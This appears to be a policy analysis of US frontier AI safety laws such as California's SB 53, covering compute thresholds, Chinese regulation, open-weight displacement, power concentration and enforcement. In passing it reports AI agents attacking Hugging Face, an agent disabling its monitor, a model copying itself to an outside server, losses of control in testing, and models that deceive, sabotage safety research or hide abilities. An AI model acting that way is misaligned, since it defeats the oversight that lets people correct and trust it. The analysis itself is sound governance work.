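Threefold is now near the low end of the estimates. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two- to sixfold a year, from a 2024 study. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the compute needed to reach a given capability falls severalfold a year, and possibly tenfold or more. The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to frontier development. That estimate is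 based on tracking which model has used the least training compute to reach each level of a benchmark index.

| Annual fall in compute for the same capability | Time from 10^27 to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 40 months |
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI measures how cheaply a developer can catch up with an existing capability, which is also what matters for displacement. But MIRI's rate includes gains from copying and from tuning models to the benchmark, so it probably overstates how fast practical ability gets cheaper. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains from 2017 to 2023 to the move to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and to a better balance between model size and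 training data. Both changes help more at larger scale, so small developers may gain less from such advances than the averages imply.

A reasonable but uncertain assumption is that the computation needed to reach a given capability currently falls tenfold each year. At that rate, a capability first reached with 10^27 operations would need only 10^26, the legal threshold, 12 months later. That is shorter than the time between the enactment of Illinois's law and its first audits.

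Some highly capable models were already trained with far less compute than the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, though it labels the figure speculative. Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, scored almost as well on Epoch AI's index with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24. That is about an eleventh of GPT-5's compute, a seventeenth of the state threshold, and below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Kimi K3 is much larger, at 2.8 trillion parameters, so it probably comes closer to the state threshold or exceeds it.

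The newest American models should stay above a fixed compute threshold, since frontier training compute is growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). But as older capabilities take less compute to reach, models below the threshold will have them too. Legislators could lower the threshold, although *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute limits would probably stop working altogether if one consumer graphics processor could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

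### What does China require?

Displacement to Chinese models would matter less if China regulated the same risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes rules that are stricter than California's about releases but cover catastrophic risks much less. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must register a public-facing model that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before release. The company must show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and is reliable. A recommended national standard adds detailed tests for 31 kinds of risk, mostly about content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability.

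China's guidance goes further than its binding rules. A non-binding government framework, updated in September 2025, lists loss of human control and help with weapons of mass destruction among the risks of AI. Separate emergency guidelines sort incidents into four severity levels and recommend real-time monitoring.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, also made voluntary pledges to assess their models before release and keep testing them afterward. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability, but it has not published the results. In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework that companies can choose to adopt. It sets "yellow lines" that call for extra safeguards and "red lines" that can stop a model's development or release.

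Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and make frontier developers maintain safety policies, much as SB 53 does. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report from the World Internet Conference, recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and keep a way to shut systems down. Researchers at Renmin University of China and the University of Cambridge co-led the report. Its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, but none from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, which make the leading open-weight models.

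Z.ai has voluntarily shown some restraint. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August, Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. By mid-October, Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model for hacking, so the restriction apparently lasted two months at most.

If an attacker switches to a Chinese model, its developer faces real regulation, but little of it concerns catastrophic misuse. If he downloads the weights, no regulator in either country supervises how he uses them. A Chinese requirement to test for catastrophic risks would therefore have to apply before a developer releases the weights.

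### Does delay reduce misuse or only postpone it?

People who favor resilience argue that if an attacker can download an equivalent model in six months, controls on frontier developers only postpone the attack. They would rather put the effort into fixing software, screening DNA orders and preparing for outbreaks. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, adds that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

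UK AISI describes the lag before attackers have anything equivalent to the best closed models as "preparation time" for defenders, who can use those models in the meantime. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders. The Next Web reports his example of a ransomware gang that changes its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do.

The amount of harm a delay prevents depends on how quickly defenders repair their systems. Suppose the harm attackers do each month is proportional to the number of systems still exposed to a new capability. Defenders start repairs when a closed model with that capability appears, and they halve the number of exposed systems every h months. If attackers must wait L months for an equivalent model, the delay prevents a share 1 − 2^(−L/h) of the harm they would have done with immediate access. The repair times below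 are invented, and the values of L span most of the range of recent estimates.

| Time to halve the exposed systems | 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 9-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 60% | 80% | 88% |
| 12 months | 21% | 33% | 41% |
| 36 months | 7% | 13% | 16% |

A web browser belongs near the top row because it updates automatically, while old hospital equipment may belong at the bottom. Biological defenses such as better ventilation would also take years. These percentages are upper limits because they assume that safeguards on the closed model hold throughout the delay. The delay prevents nothing if nobody starts repairs until the open model arrives.

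Delay and resilience therefore work best together, but resilience depends on how quickly users install fixes. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's public code before the update reaches users. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders need to deliver updates faster as well as find more flaws.

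Open models have also been used in at least one real attack. Axios cites researchers at the security company Dream, who found that an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents.

### Why the objection is weaker for loss of control

Displacement matters less when nobody is looking for another tool to cause harm. If monitoring at OpenAI stops an agent from breaking out, it has prevented that escape even if a Chinese company releases the weights of a similar model six months later.

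Controls at the frontier also make sense because large developers run the most capable systems first, often before the public knows they exist, and nobody outside has had a chance to prepare. By the time an open-weight model reaches the same level, defenders have had months to use comparable models, and researchers may have learned how such systems fail. If the worst outcome requires an AI system that can outmatch everyone trying to stop it, the first system at a new level of capability is probably more dangerous than later ones.

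This advantage has limits. Anyone who downloads a capable agent can run it without monitoring, so accidents that large developers have learned to prevent could recur elsewhere. A foreign laboratory could also reach a new level of capability first, especially if American developers slow down. Amodei's plan for pacing therefore limits any slowdown to the lead that American companies hold. If a Chinese laboratory got there first, China's release rules might not help, because they apply to public-facing services and loss of control can begin in internal use.

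The laws protect less against misuse if developers they don't cover catch up with the frontier companies sooner, unless defenders use the time before then to prepare. Their protection against a company losing control of AI it uses internally depends more on whether they bind the frontier companies and require effective precautions for that use.

### Compute, revenue or tested capability?

Legislators can use training compute, company revenue or tests of a model's capabilities to decide which developers and models a law covers, but each method misses different ones.

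| Threshold | Main advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A developer can estimate it before training starts | Efficient models, such as Kimi K2.5, and models that learned cheaply from another model's answers |
| Company revenue | It spares small companies and is fairly easy to check | Capable developers with few paying customers, such as Z.ai |
| Tested capability | It measures the danger more directly | Dangers nobody tests for, abilities a model hides, and abilities developers add after the test |

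SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to companies that meet both the compute and revenue thresholds. This keeps costs down for small companies, but it also exempts capable developers from those duties if they fall below either threshold. The FRONTIER Act would narrow the revenue gap with its $50 million revenue minimum, which Z.ai's 2025 revenue already meets. To be covered, however, Z.ai would also need to have spent $1 billion on AI development in 36 months.

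Measuring compute is still useful because it can alert a regulator before a dangerous model exists. However, it counts only what one developer used, and a company that trains on another model's answers also benefits from the compute used to train that model. Post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training, can also produce large gains. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its improvements came from post-training. California's rule would count this compute because it includes fine-tuning, but the total could still fall below the threshold.

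The World Internet Conference report defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed compute threshold, so its definition would cover efficient models as well as expensive ones. But somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the duties apply, and a small developer may lack the money or skill to do it well. A model's abilities can also change after the test, especially if its weights are public and others can train it further.

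A law could first use compute or spending to decide who must run a short set of standard tests, then use the results to decide who bears heavier duties. The EU already presumes that models above its compute threshold warrant heavier duties, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold for them. Developers would have to test open-weight models before release, because they can't recall the copies if a model later proves dangerous.

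## Could the laws miss the largest dangers or make them worse?

The state laws' definition of catastrophic risk covers AI-assisted biological attacks, cyberattacks by unsupervised AI, and loss of control. Some critics think the largest dangers from AI lie outside that definition. Others think the laws could add to the danger, for example by slowing defenders or giving officials a new way to punish companies.

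### Harm without a single incident

Most writing about AI catastrophes describes a sudden event, such as a takeover by a system far more intelligent than people. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the "decisive" hypothesis and proposes an "accumulative" alternative. In the accumulative version, disinformation, security failures, surveillance and lost jobs interact over many years and weaken the institutions that normally absorb shocks. Eventually a modest shock that a healthier society would have survived causes failures that spread from one system to the next.

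SB 53 leaves out harms that accumulate across many incidents because it requires all the deaths or damage to come from a single one. A final collapse might count as a single incident, but by then AI's contribution would be spread over years and many companies. The hypothesis that accumulated harms could lead to such a collapse is also hard to test. Kasirzadeh does not say at what point the harms become critical, so a regulator could not tell how close a society is to that point.

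In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a danger that could arise without a collapse or a disobedient machine. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Wages make up about 60% of US output and consumer spending about 70%, so companies depend on people as workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate citizens and listen to them.

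If AI does most of the work people do now, and does it better and more cheaply, companies and states will depend less on people. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses business to one that doesn't. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Companies that profit from the change can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse. People might stay comfortable for a long time while losing the ability to decide what the economy is for. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land, energy or food.

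This process also falls outside the single-incident condition and need not involve any of the conduct that SB 53 lists. Each AI system could do what its owner wants and pass every safety test. The EU's definition of systemic risk, which includes serious effects on society as a whole, comes closer to covering it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts describe a society sliding toward disaster, with each change reinforcing the next and no meaningful opposition. In practice, people organize, vote and strike, and they often act before a technology has the effects they expect. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that economic pressure would also weaken the political and cultural means of resistance. Jedlička's point is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it is less reassuring about the outcome, since he expects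 serious social conflict instead.

Rewriting SB 53's definition would probably do little about either danger. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that society would have to manage gradual loss of control largely "downstream", through the way it adopts AI and meets people's economic needs. Tax law, labor law and election law affect both much more than a developer's safety plan does. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

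### Concentration of power

A faster version of the same argument is that a small group of people could use AI to take or keep power. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse orders. A leader with enough obedient AI agents would need far fewer of them. That leader could be a head of government or an executive at a company whose unreleased models are well ahead of everyone else's. People who consider this the larger danger point out that solving the alignment problem would not remove it, because a perfectly obedient system would also obey someone seizing power illegitimately.

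The conduct clauses exclude most of this because, apart from help with weapons of mass destruction, they cover only models that act without human oversight or evade control. A model that executives closely direct in a coup does neither, so the definition applies less as their control increases.

Some precautions against loss of control would also help against misuse by executives. Outside evaluators who can read logs of what AI agents do inside a company could detect such misuse as well as a misbehaving model. SB 53's whistleblower protections might also cover an employee who reported a crime, but the act would not require the company to assess the risk of a coup beforehand.

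### Lawful government and military use

The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Legislators added this exemption by amendment, according to a California Assembly analysis. Critics can argue that governments are the most dangerous users because they have weapons, personal data and legal authority that criminals lack. A system that selects military targets or monitors a whole population could do great harm while operating legally and under human control.

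A state would struggle to regulate federal military operations anyway, so much of the restraint has come from AI companies' contracts. Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons. SiliconANGLE reports that the Defense Department asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" instead. After Anthropic refused, President Trump banned federal agencies from using its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, which stopped defense contractors from using Claude.

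The government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. In August, a federal judge in California ruled against one designation, but on September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. That decision lets the government treat a supplier's limits on the use of its models as a supply-chain risk even if the supplier has no hostile intent, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains. Anthropic has challenged the decision, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

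SB 53 doesn't require developers to assess lawful federal uses. If the appeals court's decision stands, a developer that forbids such uses by contract risks losing government business. Congress could limit military AI, but the frontier safety bills address the conduct of developers and leave that of the armed forces to other law.

### Does the focus on catastrophe neglect present harms?

Some critics also object that focusing on catastrophe takes attention from people whom AI already harms. A system that wrongly denied benefits to 100,000 people might never cause a death or a $1 billion loss in one incident. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) makes a broader version of this argument about rules modeled on the EU's. Ranking risks means deciding whose interests count most, and Fry argues that such rankings tend to reproduce existing inequalities and exclude marginalized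 groups. She adds that nobody can calculate the probability of some AI harms, so a ranking can look more scientific than it is.

The usual reply is that the two kinds of harm need different rules. Discrimination in hiring depends on how an employer uses a system, and that system may be far too small to meet a compute threshold. Regulators can look for discrimination in thousands of past decisions and order compensation, but they need to act on a pandemic before the first case. The EU's AI Act bans some uses, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for systems used in hiring, education and policing. A separate part of the Act sets duties for the most capable models.

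This reply answers the claim that one law should cover everything, but it doesn't show that legislators have time for both kinds of law. Fry's argument is about how such rules define risk, so it is weak evidence that SB 53 displaced a discrimination law. Kasirzadeh offers a different response to the dispute, which is that rules against manipulation, surveillance and discrimination also help prevent a catastrophe if small harms can accumulate into one.

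### False assurance

First, a law could increase risk by making people less careful. A legislator who knows that every large developer has a published safety plan may see less need for inspections, and a hospital may give an AI agent more access than it otherwise would. If the plans are weak or out of date, their confidence is misplaced.

*Silent Revision* (2026) provides evidence for part of this mechanism. It compares the changes across every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks with each company's own account of them. The "silent revision rate" is the share of material changes to commitments that the company's account does not identify. The study concludes that outsiders often cannot follow how these documents change, and that the omissions are not random. It does not measure the other part of the mechanism, which is whether anyone took less care as a result.

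Companies were publishing such plans before any law required them to, so the law is responsible only for the extra confidence that official backing creates. SB 53 also requires a company to justify material changes, which gives the attorney general grounds to challenge an unexplained one. Readers can reduce the remaining danger by grading the plans. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that repeated public scoring would show whether a company's practices are improving or getting worse, and would help regulators find gaps and investors judge their exposure.

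False assurance would do the most damage if it led Congress to pass a law that copied SB 53 and overrode state laws, because that could block stronger rules for years. This objection to false assurance applies less to adequacy assessments and emergency powers, which don't depend on readers noticing that a plan is weak. But if a verifier wrongly approved a plan, the approval could create even more misplaced confidence.

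### Defenders and smaller companies

Regulation could also delay tools that protect people. If a new model is the best available at finding software flaws, defenders have to work with something worse until it is released. The same applies to a model that helps design vaccines. A duty to publish a plan causes little delay, since SB 53 lets a company publish its transparency report on the day of release. The problem can arise when a government has the power to block a release. The federal order of June 2026 cut defenders off from Anthropic's newest models for more than two weeks. An order that exempted vetted defenders would avoid much of this harm.

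The claim about competition depends on fixed costs, because writing a framework, running tests and paying auditors cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. If compliance cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, it would take 1% of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.01% at one with $50 billion. A company at the FRONTIER Act's spending minimum of $1 billion over three years would pay about 1.5% of its annual development costs.

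Published estimates are a poor guide to what AI laws actually cost. The American Enterprise Institute reports that AI legislation could cost billions of dollars across the economy but calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable". As an alternative, it asked three chatbots to play compliance officers at companies subject to a California privacy rule and a federal Commerce Department rule. Privacy rules apply to many ordinary businesses, while SB 53's heaviest duties apply to perhaps five to eight developers, so neither approach helps much in estimating the cost of frontier laws.

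SB 53 addresses most of the complaint by exempting companies below a revenue threshold from the framework duty and the civil penalties. A block on releases is harder on small companies. A young company with one product might run out of money during a three-month delay that Google can wait out. Limits on the pace of development could favor the leading companies even more, because they stay ahead if everyone slows down equally. These limits may also require rivals to coordinate, which raises antitrust problems.

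### The lead over China

Opponents of regulation also argue that if American companies slow down, China could develop the most powerful AI first. *AI acceleration*, a commentary in favor of faster development, links this fear to the philosopher Toby Ord's scenario of a "world in chains", in which a global totalitarian regime uses surveillance to make resistance impossible. Such a regime might never fall, so people who take the scenario seriously would accept considerable risk to avoid it.

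Some provisions would use up more of the American lead than others. Recent estimates put the best Chinese open-weight models four to nine months behind the frontier. Disclosure should use up almost none of that time, because staff can write a framework while training continues. A 90-day emergency order would use up half of a six-month lead for the developer it named, but other American companies could continue.

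The objection is strongest when the slowdown is long. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a regulator that caps the risk a laboratory may create in any month but has only a 12-month lead over a rival. In one version of the model, the strictest cap would require an initial pause of 35.5 months. A cap about ten times looser would require an initial pause of 10.5 months, which fits within the lead. On these assumptions, a government could not promise both to keep monthly risk very low and to preserve its lead unless the rival slowed down too.

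The argument also holds only if losing the lead is worse than the accident the slowdown might prevent. Someone who thinks an American lab in a hurry could lose control of its own system would not see building it first as a victory.

### State power over a general technology

People can use AI models to write, get advice and argue on almost any subject, so an official who can withhold permission to release them has influence far beyond biosecurity. The official might cite safety as the reason to delay a release by a company that criticized the government, or to demand changes to a model's political answers.

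The Anthropic dispute shows that this worry is realistic. Fortune (2026) reports that District Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism and wanted to make an example of it. The government used procurement statutes, not a frontier safety law. According to National Law Review, officials had traditionally used one of those statutes against hostile or compromised suppliers. Rejecting a safety law would therefore still leave officials with considerable power over AI companies, under statutes written for other purposes.

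Some provisions are much more open to abuse than others. California's attorney general can sue a company for breaking its own published plan, but can't use SB 53 to forbid a release. New York gives regulators more discretion. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), they can write rules themselves, while California relies on recommendations to its legislature. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would carry the greatest risk of abuse, even though the bill limits the grounds for them and how long they can last, and provides for a hearing.

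Those limits may not be enough. The courts took about six months to issue their main rulings on the Anthropic designations, so a company could win its case long after a 90-day order had expired. A fast hearing before an independent judge would protect companies better than a right to sue later.

### When does slowing down lower the total risk?

Several of these claims depend on whether delay makes a dangerous technology safer. Economists have found conditions under which it does the opposite.

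*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) starts from the premise that halting technological progress is not safe once risky technologies exist. A world that stopped inventing today would still face some chance of nuclear war every year. Faster progress can shorten the dangerous period by bringing protective technologies sooner. It also makes societies richer, and richer societies will pay more for safety. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the result could be fewer years of risk, even if each year is more dangerous.

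Experiments with new technology carry a risk of their own. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes from the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that doing the same experiments sooner leaves this "transition risk" unchanged. It grows only if the danger rises more than proportionally with the speed of experimentation. Suppose the danger per year rises with the square of speed. Doubling the speed makes each year four times as dangerous and halves the number of years, so transition risk doubles. Meanwhile the risk from existing technology halves. A simplified version of the trade-off is

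total hazard = A/v + B × v

where v is speed relative to today, A is the hazard from existing technology at today's speed, and B is the hazard from experiments. Hazard here is risk added up over time, and the total is lowest when v equals the square root of A/B. With invented values of 0.16 for A and 0.04 for B, doubling the speed lowers the total from 0.20 to 0.16. If the two values are swapped, doubling the speed raises the total to 0.34, and halving it gives 0.16.

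The result does not apply directly to AI laws. In a 2024 draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner considered speeding up all technologies together, while a frontier AI law would slow one technology and leave most protective ones unaffected. They also acknowledged that acceleration can raise risk if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration contributes directly to the danger. Supporters of limiting the pace of AI development think both conditions hold for AI. The case for faster development is strongest if AI itself provides much of the protection.

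Even people who agree about the probabilities may disagree about how fast AI should be developed. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much extinction risk a planner would accept for faster growth. The answer depends on risk aversion, which in this kind of model also determines how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer. The planner accepts very little risk when risk aversion is above one, however fast the economy would grow, but much more when it is one or below.

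Competition between laboratories changes the calculation again. In Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each laboratory chooses how much compute to spend on making its models more capable. As in Gan's study of how a laboratory divides its compute, delay helps only if safety research learns enough in the extra time to outweigh the longer exposure to danger. In the main scenario it does, yet racing laboratories still refuse to slow down. Each accepts another month of delay only if

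V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

V is the hazard that the extra month removes, N is the number of laboratories, and r is the monthly cost of waiting for profits. κ measures how much a head start improves a laboratory's chance of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that the winner gets. With three laboratories, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, so the month must remove about 8.3 percentage points of hazard before a laboratory would accept the delay. Under a single rule for the whole industry, removing 0.25 percentage points would be enough to justify the delay, because the danger to everyone would be counted and no laboratory would gain on another.

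| Situation in Gan's model | Compute spent on capability research | Time to AI that outperforms top experts | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three under a common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

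The 75% starting risk is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. Restraint by one laboratory lowers the risk much less. When only one of the three slows to the common rule's pace, the others still spend 35% of their compute on capability research, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%.

Gan's model also suggests that audits could lower the risk without a limit on speed. If every laboratory were required to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of compute, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the laboratories would respond by racing faster, which would cancel part of the benefit. The model leaves out foreign competitors and the benefits that customers lose through delay, both of which weaken its case for a very long slowdown.

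In another model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), splitting an industry's resources among more companies shifts them from safety toward speed, and consolidation can sometimes improve matters. A law that drove out smaller developers might therefore slow the race, but fewer companies would then control the most powerful AI.

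## What have the laws changed so far?

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, which is far too short to show whether it makes a catastrophe less likely. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the law cuts the annual chance of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.8%. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe would then rise from about 90% to 92%, so even ten years without one would be almost no evidence that the law worked.

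The effect of California's act is also hard to isolate, because most large developers already had voluntary safety plans and the state keeps much of the evidence confidential. The act exempts incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use and employees' whistleblower reports from the state's public records law, according to the California Legislature's summary.

Outsiders can still observe the wording of the published frameworks, disputes over whether companies followed them, court cases and new legislation. These provide evidence about whether the law changes what companies do, gives the government better information, or makes a stronger law easier to pass.

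### Have companies changed what they do?

There is little sign so far that SB 53 has made companies more careful. The best baseline is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study from just before the law took effect. In it, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere, on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each score, they give the passage they relied on and their reasoning.

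Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. SaferAI also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best company on each criterion. That is three times the median and would require no new practices.

| Area | What a good framework explains | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | Who makes safety decisions and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
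| Risk treatment | Which safeguards the company will use and how it will verify them | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | How the company looks for known and unknown risks | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk the company accepts and how it measures risk | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, and companies could close part of it by appointing people. Of the twelve companies, only Anthropic described a role like executive risk officer in any detail. Three others mentioned a similar one, and the remaining eight scored zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

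The other gaps need more research. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depended on words like "severe" that nobody can measure. Most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers outside familiar categories such as biological weapons and hacking. Companies mostly described research still to be done on loss of control, about seven months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

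SaferAI scored what companies promised in writing, not whether they kept their promises or how well the safeguards worked, so a company's score doesn't measure how safe it is. The scores also don't account for how dangerous each company's models are. Suppose one company's models would have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year without precautions, and its detailed framework halves that. Another company has almost no framework, but its much weaker models have only a 0.01% chance. The first company would score far higher and still be 50 times as likely to cause a disaster.

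The scores show how firmly an outsider could hold each company to its plan, which matters now that SB 53 makes those plans binding.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusation under SB 53, saying that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework. The Midas Project argued that, at this level, the framework's wording required safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

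OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It had no definitive test of this ability, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

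Outsiders can't easily tell whether the model was autonomous enough to need the safeguards. But the Midas Project has a good point about procedure, since OpenAI could have clarified its framework before the release. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and it has not announced any penalty under SB 53.

The dispute shows that critics of a broken safety promise can now point to a specific law with financial penalties. But this also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can hardly break a promise that it "may consider" a pause, and SaferAI found such phrases attached to some of the most important decisions. It also found that some companies had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. SB 53 still allows companies to weaken their commitments if they publish their reasons.

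Competition could weaken the promises too. Several companies judge their own risk partly by comparison with their rivals. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that Anthropic's approach allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer passes a dangerous threshold without such safeguards. That may be reasonable if one company's restraint no longer prevents the harm, but it also means one careless developer could lead others to lower their standards.

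Mengesha mainly criticizes the plans for concentrating on prevention and neglecting what companies would do together if prevention failed. For example, they contain no clear response to a model that copies itself to an outside server but cannot yet improve itself. He proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file their planned responses to such scenarios. Officials could then find conflicts between these responses before an emergency, and a company might forfeit a bond if it failed to act as promised.

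California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack doesn't show that the frameworks are enforceable either. The cover of Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only older laws, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public and failed to follow its own internal policies. SB 53 prohibits similar conduct, but only in relation to catastrophic risk and the published framework. California's unfair competition law also covers business practices that violate other statutes, so SB 53 could still be relevant to the case. Bonta may have chosen the older laws simply because they are broader and easier to use.

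Europe is another test case, but there is little evidence so far. A company can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing the code of practice for general-purpose models. Signatories must submit a framework to the EU's AI Office that meets specified criteria, so they have less freedom over what the framework contains than companies do in California. They must also describe how they intend their models to behave, but OpenAI and Anthropic had published such descriptions before the code existed.

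GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) reports that companies have sometimes released new models late in the EU and UK, or not at all. The AI Act can't fully explain this, because it does not apply in the UK. A late release in Europe would also do little to prevent a catastrophe, since a pandemic or cyberattack that began elsewhere could still spread there.

### Does the government know more?

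SB 53 created a way for developers to send information to the state, but officials seem to have learned much of what they know about recent incidents in other ways. In early 2026, the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system and was instead giving developers contact details on its website, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. According to the same article, SB 53 starts a developer's 15-day reporting deadline when it discovers an incident but doesn't define "discover". If staff notice separate warning signs over several weeks, a company could argue for several different starting dates.

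The state said OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face attack under SB 53, so officials had to request information afterward. The group of 15 states made its demand in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta is right, officials could have learned more from a clear duty to report every loss of control than they have from his investigation.

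The state may know more than it has made public, since the confidential summaries of risk from internal use could contain important warnings. But in August, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee that reviewed SB 53, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it. If she couldn't tell, the summaries were not yet helping legislators decide how to amend the law, though they may have been useful to the emergency office.

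The first annual summary of incident reports, due in January 2027, may be hard to interpret. A low total could mean that companies had few serious incidents, read the definition narrowly or failed to report. OpenAI alone has admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing, so if the summary lists only a handful of incidents for the whole industry, the reporting system is missing most such events.

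There is even less public evidence about whistleblowers. Their reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has used SB 53's protections. Bonta's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warn of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the near future. This shows that some employees are willing to speak up, but not that SB 53 made it easier for them.

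In a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat three basic questions about California's law as open: which companies it should cover, how detailed those companies' frameworks should be, and how officials should sort information about incidents.

The right level of detail for a safety commitment is hard to choose. An auditor can't check a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards, but a full description of those safeguards could help an attacker, and very precise commitments may go out of date within months. Incident reports are also hard to sort. Both developers and the public can submit them, and a hundred complaints about a harmless fault might take more staff time than one sentence in a company's report about an agent that disabled its monitor. Officials need enough technical knowledge to recognize that the company's report is more serious.

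Officials also need people who can test what companies tell them. The report's call for stronger outside evaluation suggests that verification is still weak. Without this testing, officials may receive more documents but have little idea how reliable they are.

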